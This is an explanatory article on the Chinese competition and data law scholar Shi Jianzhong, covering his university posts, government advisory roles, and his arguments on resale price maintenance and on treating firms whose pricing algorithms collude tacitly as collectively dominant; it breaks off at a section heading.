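# Shi Jianzhong: career and work of a Chinese competition and data law scholar

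## Who is Shi Jianzhong, and what posts has he held?

Shi Jianzhong (时建中) is a Chinese scholar of competition and data law. He is a professor at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing, where he heads the data law institute and directs a data law laboratory that belongs to a Ministry of Education programme. He was a vice president of the university from 2015 until at least April 2025. He has also sat on expert groups that advised the Chinese government on competition legislation.

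Shi's two subjects, competition law and data law, meet in the regulation of large online platforms. A marketplace or ride-hailing service holds a lot of data about its users and often sets prices and rankings by algorithm, so a regulator who suspects it of abusing its position faces questions that lawyers did not consider when they developed the older rules. Shi has proposed answers to some of these questions, on how the law should treat pricing algorithms and who should hold which rights in data. The questions are still open in China. In July 2026 the newspaper *Legal Daily* (法治日报), in *【法治舆情】强化数据安全治理法治保障*, summarised the views of Chen Bing of Nankai University, Yang Changyu of Yangzhou University and other scholars, who want clearer standards for identifying monopolies built on "data + algorithms". They propose that regulators judging whether a firm dominates a market consider how much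 data it has, how unusual the data are, how capable its algorithms are and how much value its service gains as more people join.

### Competition law and the Anti-Monopoly Law

Competition law stops firms from escaping competition except by offering a better or cheaper product. China's main competition statute is the Anti-Monopoly Law. The national legislature adopted it in 2007, effective August 2008, and first amended it in 2022.

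The law prohibits monopoly agreements, such as deals between rivals to fix prices or divide territory. A firm may hold a dominant position but may not abuse it, for example by forbidding its customers to deal with competitors. Firms above a certain size must report a planned merger before completing it, and the authority can block the merger or attach conditions if it would restrict competition. The law also prohibits government bodies from using their administrative power to restrict competition, as when a province keeps out goods from other provinces to protect its own producers.

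Three government agencies originally shared enforcement. Since 2018 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has handled it alone, and it can fine a firm up to a tenth of its previous year's sales for abusing a dominant position. In April 2021 it fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms. SAMR has much less power over government bodies, since it can only recommend that a higher authority correct them. This is one reason China also has fair competition review, which requires government bodies to check their own planned measures for harm to competition before issuing them.

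### Education and early work

Shi earned his master's degree in law and his doctorate at CUPL, according to his faculty page, CUPL's *SHI Jianzhong* (2024), which gives no year for either. The university started in 1952 as the Beijing College of Political Science and Law, formed from the law, politics and sociology departments of four older universities, and took its present name in 1983. In 2016 it had 876 teachers and about 16,000 students, according to its printed overview, CUPL's *法大概览*. Like Shi, 281 of those teachers had trained at CUPL.

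He began in company law. *The Theory of Convertible Corporate Debt* (2000) is about bonds that holders can exchange for shares in the company, and *The Theory of Corporate Law* (2006) covers the interpretation of company law and includes cases. His early grants were for related topics. The National Social Science Fund supported a study of the operation and protection of state-owned assets in 1995, and the Ministry of Science and Technology supported one on the legal framework for venture investment in 1999.

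Shi was already working on competition law when the second company law book appeared. In 2003, the year he became a professor, the Ministry of Justice supported his comparative study of anti-monopoly law, four years before China had a general statute on the subject. The change of field was smaller than it might look to a foreign lawyer, because Chinese law faculties teach competition law as part of "economic law", the branch concerned with how the state regulates the economy. CUPL lists two courses for him, economic law and competition law.

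The same page lists several research prizes between 1998 and 2003, without naming the winning works, and three teaching distinctions. Shi won first prize in a CUPL contest in basic teaching skills for young teachers and third prize in the equivalent contest for universities across Beijing. In 2006 he was among the ten teachers most popular with CUPL's undergraduates.

### Xinjiang, the library and the vice presidency

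From 2008 to 2011, Shi was a vice president and Party committee member at Yili Normal University in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest. ("Normal" universities in China train teachers.) The Organization Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which manages the careers of senior officials, selected him for the sixth group of officials it sent to support the region. Judging by his faculty page, this was his first post in running a university.

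Shi's connection with Xinjiang continued in April 2025, when the regional government and CUPL signed a cooperation agreement in Urumqi, the regional capital, and opened an Institute of Law-Based Governance of Xinjiang with Shi as its first dean. In *Inauguration of the Institute of Law-Based Governance of Xinjiang at CUPL*, a report for People's Daily Online, Sun (2025) describes the institute as a think tank and training body that brings together scholars of law, national security, ethnology and international relations. Its declared aims are to carry out the Party's policies for governing Xinjiang and to serve "social stability and long-term security" there.

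Back in Beijing, Shi became director of the university library in 2012. The library specialises in politics and law, and in 2016 held 2.3 million printed volumes and 82 databases. The post also had some influence outside the university, because CUPL's library chaired the national committee through which China's law libraries cooperate.

He became a vice president of CUPL in 2015. Chinese universities have several vice presidents, each of whom oversees part of the administration on the president's behalf. Shi's duties included chairing the committee that plans the development of academic disciplines. CUPL's planning office reports that he led the committee's full meeting on 14 November 2024, which chose among interdisciplinary projects with 13 members present.

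His faculty page also lists him as a member of CUPL's Party committee. In a Chinese public university, the Party committee decides important matters, including senior appointments, and the president manages the university under its leadership. At Wuhan University, for example, the Party committee's standing committee decided who would be dean of law and who would run the finance department, and the university then announced the decisions in a personnel notice, *关于毕卫民等职务任免的通知* (2024). For about ten years, Shi was one of the people running CUPL as well as one of its scholars. That helps to explain how he came to head so many of its units, and it is a reason to read the university's accounts of them with some care.

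### The competition law centre

The Research Center for Competition Law opened on 14 March 2007, five months before the legislature adopted the Anti-Monopoly Law. Shi has been its director. CUPL's *Other Research Centers* (2015) gives its purpose as research on competition law and exchange with other scholars. The centre set up a website on Chinese competition law, edited a periodical called *Competition Law Review*, and produced a commentary on the new law in 2008 and a collection of the competition laws of 31 countries in 2009. Its articles from those years deal with fairly technical points, such as how to define the market in which a firm competes and how far the law exempts agriculture. Scholars visited from Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, the United States, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

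CUPL calls its own centre "indispensable". Every dated publication in the university's description comes from 2007 to 2009, although the page dates from 2015, so it shows that the centre was busy at the start but gives little evidence of its later work. Shi was on secondment to Xinjiang for most of those years. He kept up his research from there, colleagues did much of the work, or, most likely, both. The centre also did commissioned work for clients including the State Council's Legislative Affairs Office, which prepared legislation for the central government, and two companies, North China Grid and Beijing Unicom. Electricity grids and telecommunications are industries with few or no competitors, so the two companies had a direct interest in how China would apply its competition law.

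The English description credits Shi and the centre with work on a "Law Against Unfair Competition", which is almost certainly a mistranslation of "Anti-Monopoly Law". The centre's page uses that name for a 2008 commentary that appears on Shi's faculty page, with the same publisher and year, as a book on the Anti-Monopoly Law. Readers could confuse the mistranslated name with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a separate and older statute against dishonest conduct such as passing off one's goods as another firm's or stealing trade secrets.

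### The data law institute and laboratory

Shi's move into data law followed a wider shift among Chinese legal scholars. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, trace the growth of what they call digital law. The first wave of research was about using technology in the courts. While China was preparing its Civil Code and its Personal Information Protection Law, scholars turned to privacy, platforms and algorithms, and a further phase began after a Party meeting in 2019. Song and Zhao call the subject fashionable but report the complaint that some of the work neglects basic legal theory and is an academic bubble. Shi's record changes at about the same time. In 2020 he published an article on algorithms and collusion, and the Beijing Municipal Social Science Fund supported his study of how the organisers of the Beijing Winter Olympics should collect and use personal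 information and send it abroad.

CUPL's data law institute (数据法治研究院) is also a school (数据法学院), and Shi is dean of both. Its founding date is unclear but must be after 2016, because the university's overview for that year lists 18 teaching units, 11 established research institutes and five newer ones, none of them devoted to data law. The closest is an institute for internet finance law. CUPL already offered master's and doctoral degrees in "network law", so the new institute could build on existing programs.

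The data law laboratory (数据法治实验室) is one of the Ministry of Education's laboratories for philosophy and social science. Under trial rules that the ministry, 教育部 (2023), issued in December 2023, such laboratories should use information technology to work on complex social and economic problems, and should combine the social sciences with one another and with science, engineering, agriculture and medicine. They should also train researchers and serve the decision-making of the Party and the state. The ministry sets general policy for them and supervises them from a distance. The date of the rules doesn't show when CUPL's laboratory began, since it could be older than they are.

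The clearest example of the two bodies' work is an international symposium on data and AI law that they held with two partner centres at CUPL on 24 and 25 October 2026. According to the *Legal Daily* report *聚中外法治智慧 绘数智治理蓝图*, scholars, legal practitioners and business people attended from ten countries and from the United Nations trade and development body, UNCTAD. Shi chaired the opening ceremony in the laboratory. The programme had sessions on the circulation of data, the use of digital technology in legal work, and AI governance and liability, with round tables on international comparison and competition policy. Topics included prices that algorithms tailor to individual customers, liability for AI products, the ethical risks of AI agents that imitate people, and platforms that favour their own goods over those of other sellers. These topics largely match Shi's interests, and competition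 law is still prominent among them.

The laboratory released two software products at its opening. One is for research on platform rules, the terms that online platforms impose on merchants and customers. The other is an international edition of a system for fair competition review, so a Chinese edition presumably came first. Such a system could help the many officials across China who must check draft measures for terms that restrict competition, such as a subsidy open only to local firms, but are not competition lawyers. It also follows from Shi's 2019 project, supported by SAMR, on making the review effective. *Legal Daily* reports no test results for either product and names no agency or company that uses them, so it is unclear how well they work.

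The institute also proposed an international alliance for data and AI law (数智法学国际联盟). The newspaper reported that participants responded warmly, but its article reads as if the organisers had prepared it beforehand. It appeared at 2:30 p.m. on the first day of the two-day symposium, under a headline announcing that the event had been a success. At the time of that report, the alliance was still a proposal, with no named members.

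### His present titles

It is not certain whether Shi is still a vice president. His faculty page, dated 3 December 2024, lists him as vice president, member of the Party committee, director of the library and director of the competition law centre. But the list could be several years older than that date, because the newest publications and projects on the page are from 2020 and the page mentions neither the data law institute nor the laboratory. The committee meeting of November 2024 and Sun's report of April 2025 are better evidence, and both identify him as vice president at the time of the event.

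In October 2026 *Legal Daily* named him only as director of the laboratory and dean of the institute, while giving the full titles of the university's Party secretary, Jiang Zeting, in the same paragraph. Two weeks earlier, in a report on a CUPL ceremony in Hainan, the news agency Xinhua (新华网) gave both the Party and university titles of another vice president, Liu Yanhong (*海南高院与中国政法大学共建领导干部法治教育合作基地*, 2026). Chinese official reports are usually careful about rank, so the omission suggests that Shi gave up the vice presidency between April 2025 and October 2026. This is not proof, because a report on a symposium might name only the posts in which he was acting as host. Only the two data law posts can be attributed to him with confidence as of October 2026. The faculty page is the only evidence that he remained director of the library and the competition law centre beyond 2015.

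## What part has he played in making China's competition law?

CUPL credits Shi with five government advisory roles, three in competition law and two in telecommunications. Its faculty page gives no dates for them, but the history of the bodies he advised narrows down when he held most of them.

None of these roles gave him a vote. A Chinese statute usually starts as a draft by one or more ministries. The State Council, China's cabinet, revises the draft and sends it to the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, which debates, amends and votes on it. Expert groups advise officials during this process. Their members can suggest wording, explain how other countries handle a problem or warn that a clause will not work. Officials can ignore this advice and rarely publish it, so an outsider usually can't trace a clause back to a particular professor.

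### The Anti-Monopoly Law of 2007

The State Council's Legislative Affairs Office invited Shi to join its expert group on the Anti-Monopoly Law. According to Shi Jichun (2008), in *The Antimonopoly Law and Socialist Market Economy*, the law took 20 years counting from 1987, when the State Council formed a drafting group, or 13 counting from 1994, when the legislature put the law on its programme. (Shi Jichun, of Renmin University, has a different surname, written with a different Chinese character but spelled the same in English.) Shi Jianzhong probably joined near the end of this process. In 2005 the Legislative Affairs Office supported his comparative study of anti-monopoly legislation, and the bill reached the Standing Committee in June 2006.

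According to CUPL, Shi "participated in the entire revision and examination" of the law. He was one of several scholars who did such work. Huang Yong, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, advised the State Council and then the legislature's Legal Committee until the law passed, according to Competition Policy International's *Huang Yong*. CUPL lists no role for Shi at the legislative stage.

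Shi also worked on breaking down the barriers that local governments put up against goods from elsewhere in China, in a study that the Ministry of Commerce supported in 2004. The 2007 law prohibits such barriers, but that rule is older than his study. Zhang Shouwen (2017), in *公平竞争审查制度的经济法解析*, traces it to State Council rules of 1980 and to the original Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which already barred governments from keeping out goods from other regions.

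Chinese sources confirm that the "Law Against Unfair Competition" on CUPL's English page is a mistranslation of the Anti-Monopoly Law. The page uses that name for an article in the first 2008 issue of *The Jurist*, but the journal lists the article, *Highlight Systems in the Antimonopoly Law* (Shi, 2008), under a Chinese title that includes the name of the Anti-Monopoly Law (反垄断法). The dates also rule out the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which dates from 1993. The English page describes books and articles that followed the law's "enactment and official release", all from 2007 to 2009. The legislature did not revise the 1993 law until November 2017, as Xiao Jiangping (2017) notes in *新反不正当竞争法的主要进步*, two years after CUPL posted the page.

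The words "Amendment and Review" in the group's name on the faculty page almost certainly refer to the reworking of the original bill, not to the 2022 amendment. The Legislative Affairs Office was absorbed into the Ministry of Justice in 2018. SAMR released its draft amendment for public comment on 2 January 2020, according to Mondaq's *A Practical Review Of The Draft Amendment To The Anti-Monopoly Law* (2020).

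### The Expert Advisory Group

The Anti-Monopoly Law created a State Council committee to study competition policy, assess competition in different markets, issue guidelines and coordinate enforcement. SAMR, not the committee, investigates and fines companies. The Expert Advisory Group advises the committee, so it is not directly involved in decisions against companies.

The group existed by 2011, when Wang Xiaoye of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences joined it, according to China Daily's *BIO* (2014). The committee chooses the members and renews the group from time to time. At a meeting in March 2017, the committee's deputy director gave the experts in a new group their letters of engagement, according to Wuhan University School of Law's *Professor Ning Lizhi was Appointed as an Expert* (2017). Another official urged them to concentrate on decisions by the Party's Central Committee and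 the State Council. The leadership set policy, though the members could presumably disagree about how to carry it out. About ten years after the law took effect, the group had 17 members, according to Wuhan University.

In November 2021 Shi, then an antitrust advisor, warned a webinar against overburdening the Anti-Monopoly Law, which the government had used heavily against online platforms that year. According to MLex's *China's competition law should not be overburdened, key antitrust advisor says* (2021), he accepted that this had made progress on old problems, but thought that relying too heavily on one statute would lead the government to neglect others, such as the laws for particular industries.

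It is unclear whether he still belongs to the group. The committee has since taken on unfair competition too, and is now called the State Council Anti-Monopoly and Anti-Unfair Competition Committee (国务院反垄断反不正当竞争委员会). MLex's *China's cabinet competition commission appoints 24 experts to advisory group* (2024) reports that the committee appointed the 24 in May 2024, adding new people and removing several influential members, but names none of them. CUPL's faculty page, dated December 2024, lists him as a member, but much of the page is older than that.

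Shi was a member in 2021, so he was advising the committee while the government was amending the Anti-Monopoly Law. The group very likely discussed the amendment. But nothing on the public record connects him with a particular clause, and CUPL does not credit him with drafting any of the amendment. CUPL also lists no role for him in the 2017 or 2019 revisions of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Its faculty page predates the legislature's 2025 revision of that law.

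### Trade talks, telecommunications and later studies

The Ministry of Commerce made Shi convenor of its experts on trade and competition policy for "the New Round of Multilateral Trade Negotiations". This must be the Doha Round, the World Trade Organization talks that opened in 2001. Some governments, led by the European Union, wanted the round to produce common rules on competition, but many developing countries objected, and the members dropped the subject in August 2004. The ministry was created in March 2003, so Shi's group probably did most of its work in the year and a half between those dates. China would have needed a position on international competition rules while it still had no general competition statute.

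He was also deputy head of the expert group on drafting a telecommunications law, and may have had a lot of influence over the draft. But China still had no such law in December 2024, decades after work on it began, and regulated the industry mainly through State Council regulations issued in 2000.

Shi's post as legal adviser to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which supervises China's telecommunications companies, must date from 2008 or later, because the ministry did not exist before then. In 2014, he published an article on the place of competition policy within economic policy and the use of the Anti-Monopoly Law in regulated industries. Telecommunications is an obvious case, since a state regulator and the competition authority can both claim authority over how a network operator treats its rivals.

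Government agencies continued to support his research after the law took effect. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, backed a 2016 assessment of how well the rules against regional barriers were working. SAMR supported a 2019 study on making fair competition review effective and, in 2020, the year Covid-19 broke out, a study on regulating prices in public emergencies.

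The influence of such studies is hard to measure, as the work on fair competition review shows. The State Council set up the review in 2016 through a policy document, which left its legal force uncertain where it conflicted with a law or regulation. In 2024 the government gave it a stronger legal basis by issuing a formal regulation, as recorded in *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2024)*, the annual report of the national anti-monopoly bureau (国家反垄断局). Shi's study could have contributed, but Zhang had called for such a regulation in 2017, two years before Shi's project, and many other scholars were writing about the subject by then.

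### Judging the new law

Shi criticised the law he had worked on as well as praising it. The Chinese title of his 2008 article in *The Jurist* refers to the law's distinctive systems, its highlights and its "major defects" (重大不足), though the English title mentions only the highlights. A year earlier, the competition law centre had published an article arguing that the draft's provisions on legal liability needed more work.

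Other specialists also had doubts. Wang Xiaoye, in *《中华人民共和国反垄断法》析评* (2008), welcomed the law as a milestone but expected serious difficulties over its aims, the enforcement agencies, government restrictions on competition and the overlap with industry regulators. She called its adoption only the first step in anti-monopoly legislation. So a critical article by Shi in early 2008 fit the mood among scholars, including those the government consulted.

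### Resale prices

Shi's 2017 article on resale price maintenance took a side in one of the longest disputes about the law. Resale price maintenance is when a supplier sets a fixed or minimum price for its resellers, as when a shoe company forbids shops to discount its shoes. Competition lawyers have two main ways of treating the practice. Under a per se rule, the agreement is illegal whatever its effects. Under the rule of reason, the authority or court examines the market and finds the agreement illegal only if it does more harm than good.

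Agencies and courts interpreted the 2007 law's rules on resale prices differently. Article 13 defined monopoly agreements as those that eliminate or restrict competition. Article 14 prohibited fixed and minimum resale prices. Article 15 allowed exemptions if a firm proved, among other things, that its agreement would not seriously restrict competition and would let consumers share the benefits. The agencies treated agreements that breached Article 14 as illegal unless the firm qualified for an exemption, an approach that Huang, Zhu and Zhou (2018) describe as "prohibited in principle, and exempted individually". Courts relied on the definition in Article 13 and examined the agreement's effect on competition.

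A firm could therefore lose before an agency and win in court over the same conduct, as the tyre maker Hankook did. Shanghai's price authority found that Hankook had broken the law by controlling resale prices, and a dealer sued, relying on that finding. But the Shanghai High People's Court upheld a judgment that there was no monopoly agreement. When *Political Science and Law* published Shi's article in its November 2017 issue, the journal's editors cited such conflicts as a reason for returning to the subject.

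Shi wrote the article with Hao Junqi, and its title reads like an answer to Ding Maozhong, who published an article in the same journal in January 2017 on the "legislative error" of prohibiting resale price maintenance in principle. Shi and Hao's title refers to the "legislative correctness" of the same prohibition and to improving how it works in practice. According to Tang Yaojia (2021), in *平台经济转售价格维持反垄断原则的适用*, they hold that a per se rule fits the Anti-Monopoly Law and that Chinese authorities should not blindly adopt a rule of reason that is incompatible with it. This is largely an argument about what the statute allows. Someone who holds this view can accept that a particular agreement is harmless and reply that Article 15 exists for such cases.

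Tang, an economist, takes the opposite side, arguing mainly that minimum prices can protect retailers who provide a service. A customer may try on shoes in a shop and then buy them more cheaply online, leaving the shop with the cost of the display and the staff. If enough people do this, the shop closes and the manufacturer loses a place to show its goods. A minimum price removes the reason to switch. Tang cites a 2005 study in which 26.4% of online buyers had visited a physical shop first. But Tang accepts that minimum prices can also help manufacturers or platforms keep prices high together, especially when software lets them watch one another's prices.

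Tang also reviewed 25 published Chinese cases, 20 decided by agencies and five by courts. The agencies essentially inferred illegality from the existence of the agreement, while the courts examined its effects. Fines ranged from nothing to 7% of the firm's sales in the previous year, and the decisions did not explain how the agencies calculated them. Article 15 was little help to firms because the law had no clear procedure for claiming an exemption.

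These are good criticisms of enforcement, but they don't show that the prohibition itself was wrong. All 25 cases concerned fixed or minimum prices, the two forms most likely to help firms collude, and Tang concedes that this gives the per se rule some justification. A working exemption procedure would also meet part of Tang's complaint without abandoning the prohibition. Shi and Hao wanted better implementation too, so the two sides may be closer in practice than their labels make them seem. Tang's point about shops is harder for them to answer, since a small retailer or manufacturer may not have the money or data to prove that it qualifies for an exemption.

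The law has since settled between the two positions. In a case about a Hainan feed company, the Supreme People's Court held that agencies need not prove harm to competition before fining a firm for resale price maintenance, though the firm may offer evidence against the presumption of harm or claim an exemption, as Jones Day's *China's Supreme Court Resets Resale Price Maintenance Analysis* (2019) explains. The 2022 amendment wrote a similar rule into the statute, which still prohibits fixed and minimum resale prices unless the firm proves that its agreement does not eliminate or restrict competition.

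The amendment also introduced a safe harbour for firms whose market share is below a level set by the enforcement authority. An early draft of the implementing regulation set the level at 15%, but the authority dropped that figure from the final version, according to Wang, Xue and colleagues in *Market Shares as An Important Factor in China's Resale Price Maintenance Enforcement*. Agencies did not immediately pay more attention to market share. Beijing's market regulator fined Zizhu Pharma 12.6 million yuan, 2% of its annual revenue, for controlling the resale price of a contraceptive tablet. Its decision discussed the brand's strength and the way distributors' prices converged but did not give the product's market share, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Resale Price Maintenance in China* (2023).

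Shi's side kept the prohibition and the burden of proof on the firm, and the other side gained a defence based on effects. What Shi's side kept should not be credited to his seat on the Expert Advisory Group, because the government was taking advice from both camps. Wang Xiaoye and Huang Yong have also sat on the group, and Tang lists Wang with Shi among the defenders of the strict rule and Huang among its critics. The Supreme People's Court had also reached much the same compromise before the amendment.

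### The Qualcomm case

In 2015 Shi reviewed the Qualcomm case in an English-language article for the journal *China Legal Science*. Qualcomm is an American company that makes chips for mobile phones and owns patents that any phone must use to connect to a mobile network. In February 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission, one of the agencies then enforcing competition law, fined it 6.09 billion yuan, or 8% of its 2013 sales in China. This was China's largest antitrust fine at the time.

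The commission found that Qualcomm had abused its dominant position in three ways. It charged unfairly high royalties, partly by charging for expired patents and requiring Chinese phone makers to license their own patents to it for free. It made customers who needed its essential patents license other patents too. It also refused to supply chips to phone makers that would not accept its licence terms, including a promise not to challenge those terms. Qualcomm agreed to change its practices and to calculate royalties for phones sold in China on 65% of the selling price instead of the full price.

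The finding on royalties raised the most difficult legal issue. Chinese law forbids a dominant firm to sell at unfairly high prices, whereas American antitrust law generally lets a firm that gained its monopoly lawfully charge what it likes. A regulator applying the Chinese rule has to decide what price would be fair, which is especially hard for patents because each one is different and the cost of inventing it is a poor guide to its value. CUPL lists only the title of Shi's review, so his membership of the advisory group does not show that he agreed with the commission's reasoning.

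### Reference books

Shi's books on competition law are mostly reference works for other lawyers. He published a commentary on the Anti-Monopoly Law in 2008, the year the law took effect, when there were no Chinese decisions to consult. It explains the law's provisions and the theory behind them. *Competition Laws of Thirty-One Countries* (2009) collects foreign statutes for comparison. Zhang used it in 2017 to cite a South African provision that lets the competition authority review existing laws and regulations, although Zhang's footnote gives the number of countries as 21.

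By 2018 China had a body of practice to write about, and Shi edited a casebook on the enforcement agencies' leading decisions from the law's first ten years. It shows how officials apply provisions that are often brief. He also edited a volume on the law and economics of antitrust in the internet industry. *Merger Control in China*, which LexisNexis published in English in 2018, is for foreign companies and their lawyers. A merger between two firms based outside China may need Chinese approval if both have enough sales there.

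## How would he apply the Anti-Monopoly Law to pricing algorithms?

Shi proposes extending the rules on collective dominance to firms whose pricing software produces tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by watching and responding to one another without any agreement or communication. Regulators could then treat these firms as holding a dominant position together. He made the proposal in *Expanding the Application of the Collective Dominance Institution to the Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (CUPL's translation of the title), an article in the second 2020 issue of the Chinese-language journal 中国法学 (*China Legal Science*).

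The concept of collective dominance comes from European Union law. Jiao Haitao and Song Tingting (2021), in *数字时代共同市场支配地位的认定标准*, trace Chinese research on it to a 2007 article by Li Xiaoming that attracted little attention. Interest grew after 2016. The issue of 中国法学 that carried Shi's article also had one by Zhang Chenying on the theory behind collective dominance. Shi's article stands out for applying the concept to algorithms.

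### Collusion without an agreement

The Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits monopoly agreements between rivals, including "concerted practices," in which firms coordinate without a contract or a formal decision. A concerted practice still requires some meeting of minds. Under SAMR's interim rules on monopoly agreements, for example, officials were to consider whether the firms had communicated their intentions or exchanged information. The term may therefore not cover every use of pricing software.

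An investigator would normally look for emails, meetings or phone calls, but there may be none if each firm has set up its own software to adjust prices in response to rivals' public prices. Jiao and Song point out that software also adds a step to the proof, because the investigator has to connect each firm to its algorithm and then the algorithms to the coordinated prices.

Some uses of software don't raise this difficulty. *The Algorithmic Collusion Dilemma in the Framework of Anti-Monopoly Law* (Yang, 2025) describes a 2015 American case in which Amazon sellers conspired over prices and used an algorithm to carry out the plan. The Justice Department treated this as a direct breach of the main American antitrust statute, and the case ended in a plea agreement. Firms that collude through a shared supplier of pricing software may also leave evidence in their dealings with the supplier.

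The law is harder to apply when each firm's program reacts to the market by itself. The program may follow a rule its owner chose, such as matching the market leader's price, or it may learn by trial and error that high prices are the most profitable. In the second case, Yang notes, the firm may not know that its prices have aligned with its rivals'. In an American lawsuit over hotel prices in Las Vegas, the court dismissed the claim because it found no explicit agreement between the hotels.

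Software can keep prices high without an agreement because algorithms detect a rival's price cut and respond fast enough to remove most of the profit from it, as Xu Lei (2025), an economist at Liaoning University, explains in *算法合谋、“协议”界定与司法实践*.

In an invented example, several sellers charge the same high price, and one considers cutting it. The cut would win some of its rivals' customers and earn the seller an extra 80 yuan a day until the rivals respond. After that, the seller would earn 60 yuan a day less than it did at the old price. The seller looks 60 days ahead.

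Suppose the rivals take 30 days to respond. The seller gains 30 × 80 = 2,400 yuan and then loses 30 × 60 = 1,800, so the cut is profitable. If the rivals' software responds after one day, the seller gains 80 yuan and loses 59 × 60 = 3,540, so it does better to keep its price unchanged. With these numbers, the cut loses money if rivals respond within 25 days. Expecting a quick response is enough to deter each seller from cutting its price, even if the sellers never contact one another.

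The illustration starts with prices that are already high and equal. Sellers may find it much harder to reach such prices without communicating, especially if their costs or products differ. In *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke point to emerging evidence of this kind of collusion and disagree with some economists who, they say, consider it unlikely, if not impossible.

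Scholars also disagree about how harmful algorithmic collusion is. Qi Yudong, Cai Chengwei and Zhang Xinggang (2021), in *数字平台智能算法的反竞争效应研究*, would ban deliberate algorithmic collusion outright but judge the "passive" kind cautiously, case by case. They think prices reached through algorithmic collusion may be closer to the true price. If they are right, a regulator who assumes that similar prices harm customers will sometimes punish firms for efficient pricing.

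### Treating the firms as jointly dominant

To establish abuse of collective dominance, the authority must prove that the firms dominate the market together and have abused that position, but it does not have to prove that they communicated. According to Jiao and Song, the EU adopted the idea because communication is hard to prove in cases of tacit collusion. The EU treaty prohibits abuse by "one or more" firms, and the EU's courts accept that several firms can be dominant together if they behave in the market like a single entity.

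Jiao and Song cite Shi's argument that the widespread use of algorithms greatly simplifies the requirements for establishing collective dominance, because it changes the market conditions that affect the risk of collusion. They add that firms in a traditional market can usually follow one another closely only if there are few of them. Software, they argue, makes prices more visible, predicts what rivals will do and responds to price cuts at once, so firms may be able to act alike even in a market with many sellers.

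The Anti-Monopoly Law does not use the term "collective dominance", but some of its presumptions apply to groups of firms. The authority may presume that one firm is dominant if it has at least half the market, that two firms are if they have at least two-thirds between them, and that three are if they have at least three-quarters. A member of such a group with less than a tenth of the market is not presumed dominant. A firm can rebut any of these presumptions by proving that it is not dominant. The table shows how the presumptions apply to four invented markets.

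| Market shares (%) | Firms presumed dominant |
|---|---|
| 45, 35, 8, 7, 5 | The two largest, with 80% together |
| 30, 25, 22, 15, 8 | The three largest, with 77% together |
| 55, 15, 15, 9, 6 | The largest alone, the largest with either 15% firm (70%), or all three (85%) |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | None, since any three have only 60% |

Jiao and Song use market shares of 55%, 15% and 15% to show what is wrong with these rules. If the largest firm controls the market, the other two can't also control it, yet the law allows the authority to presume that they do. The exclusion of small firms is also odd, because if two firms have two-thirds of a market and one has less than a tenth, the other must have more than 56% and can already be presumed dominant alone. More importantly, two firms may have two-thirds of a market and still compete fiercely.

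The market with five equal firms is a bigger problem for Shi's proposal. If software lets many firms coordinate, the authority will need help most in markets like this one, where the presumptions don't apply. It could still try to prove joint dominance from other evidence, such as the firms' control over prices and the obstacles facing new sellers, but that takes more work, and the law gives little guidance on how to do it for a group.

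### What abuse would the authority have to prove?

Since dominance alone is legal, the authority would also have to show abuse. The most obvious charge is selling at unfairly high prices. As in the Qualcomm case, it would be difficult to decide what price would have been fair. The authority could compare the firms' prices with those they charged before adopting the software, or with prices in places where sellers don't use it, but costs and demand may also differ.

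Another possible charge is discrimination between customers. According to Li Qian and Niels Philipsen (2023), in *人工智能驱动下算法价格歧视的反垄断规制*, the firm must be dominant and must treat trading partners in the same position differently, without a good reason, in a way that restricts or may restrict competition. They argue that the law allows consumers to count as trading partners. This would help if the software charged some customers more than others, but tacit collusion can also produce one high price for everybody.

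The law also lets the authority identify kinds of abuse that the statute does not list, so the authority could try to treat the parallel pricing as the abuse without calculating a fair price. But firms in competitive markets also match one another's prices, and a regulator can hardly order them to ignore what their competitors charge. Shi's remedy removes the need to prove an agreement, but the authority would still need a way to tell harmful price-matching from the ordinary kind.

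### When do separate firms count as one?

Chinese authorities had used collective dominance before Shi wrote, mainly against makers of drug ingredients. In a 2017 case about isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, nine companies were certified to make the ingredient but only three were making it. Two of those three had a combined share of at least 77.14% throughout 2013 to 2016. The National Development and Reform Commission presumed from this that the two were dominant and, as Jiao and Song complain, did not examine the links between them.

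SAMR, its successor as enforcer, did more in a 2018 case about the antihistamine chlorpheniramine, which only Hunan Erkang and Henan Jiushi produced. SAMR started from their market shares, but also relied on a strategic cooperation agreement between them, a possible purchase of shares and their coordinated conduct. Jiao and Song think this came close to the right test, though SAMR did not explain how these factors related to one another. The same approach would be hard to use against firms whose only connection is that their software reads the same prices.

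SAMR later listed some factors for officials to consider, including the structure and transparency of the market, how similar the products are and whether the firms behave alike. Jiao and Song object that the list gives no order or weights. They propose four elements instead:

- The market, or an economic link between the firms, makes it easy for them to keep acting alike. Algorithms can create such a market even where there are many sellers.
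- The firms behave so much alike that they resemble a single firm. They may still compete in some respects, but not substantially.
- The firms share an "anti-competitive awareness". Each knows that following the others may restrict competition and does it anyway.
- Competitors, customers and consumers cannot keep the group in check.

These elements would protect a firm that merely copies a competitor. Jiao and Song argue that awareness requires firms to follow each other, with each adjusting to the other's response. As evidence of awareness, they would look for a system that monitors members and punishes those that deviate. They take this from the EU's Airtours case, in which the court required the Commission to show that firms in the group could retaliate against one that departed from the common policy.

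But requiring awareness brings back some of the difficulty that collective dominance was supposed to avoid. If a self-learning program raised prices without its owner's knowledge, the owner may have had no such awareness. An authority could point to how quickly the program responds to price cuts, but a program built to compete hard would also respond quickly.

The requirement that nobody can keep the group in check is also a problem for Shi's claim that algorithms make collective dominance easier to prove. Algorithms may make it easier to show that firms act together, but they don't in themselves stop new sellers from entering or customers from going elsewhere. Jiao and Song accept that entry barriers may be low in markets where algorithms help firms coordinate. High prices in such a market would attract new sellers, so the group might not be dominant.

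When Jiao and Song supported extending collective dominance to algorithms, Jiao was a professor at CUPL, Song was a master's student there, and Shi was one of its vice presidents, so they were not complete outsiders. They said bluntly that the existing rules were not ready for this use, but they thought it better to improve the test than to abandon it.

### Widening concerted practice instead

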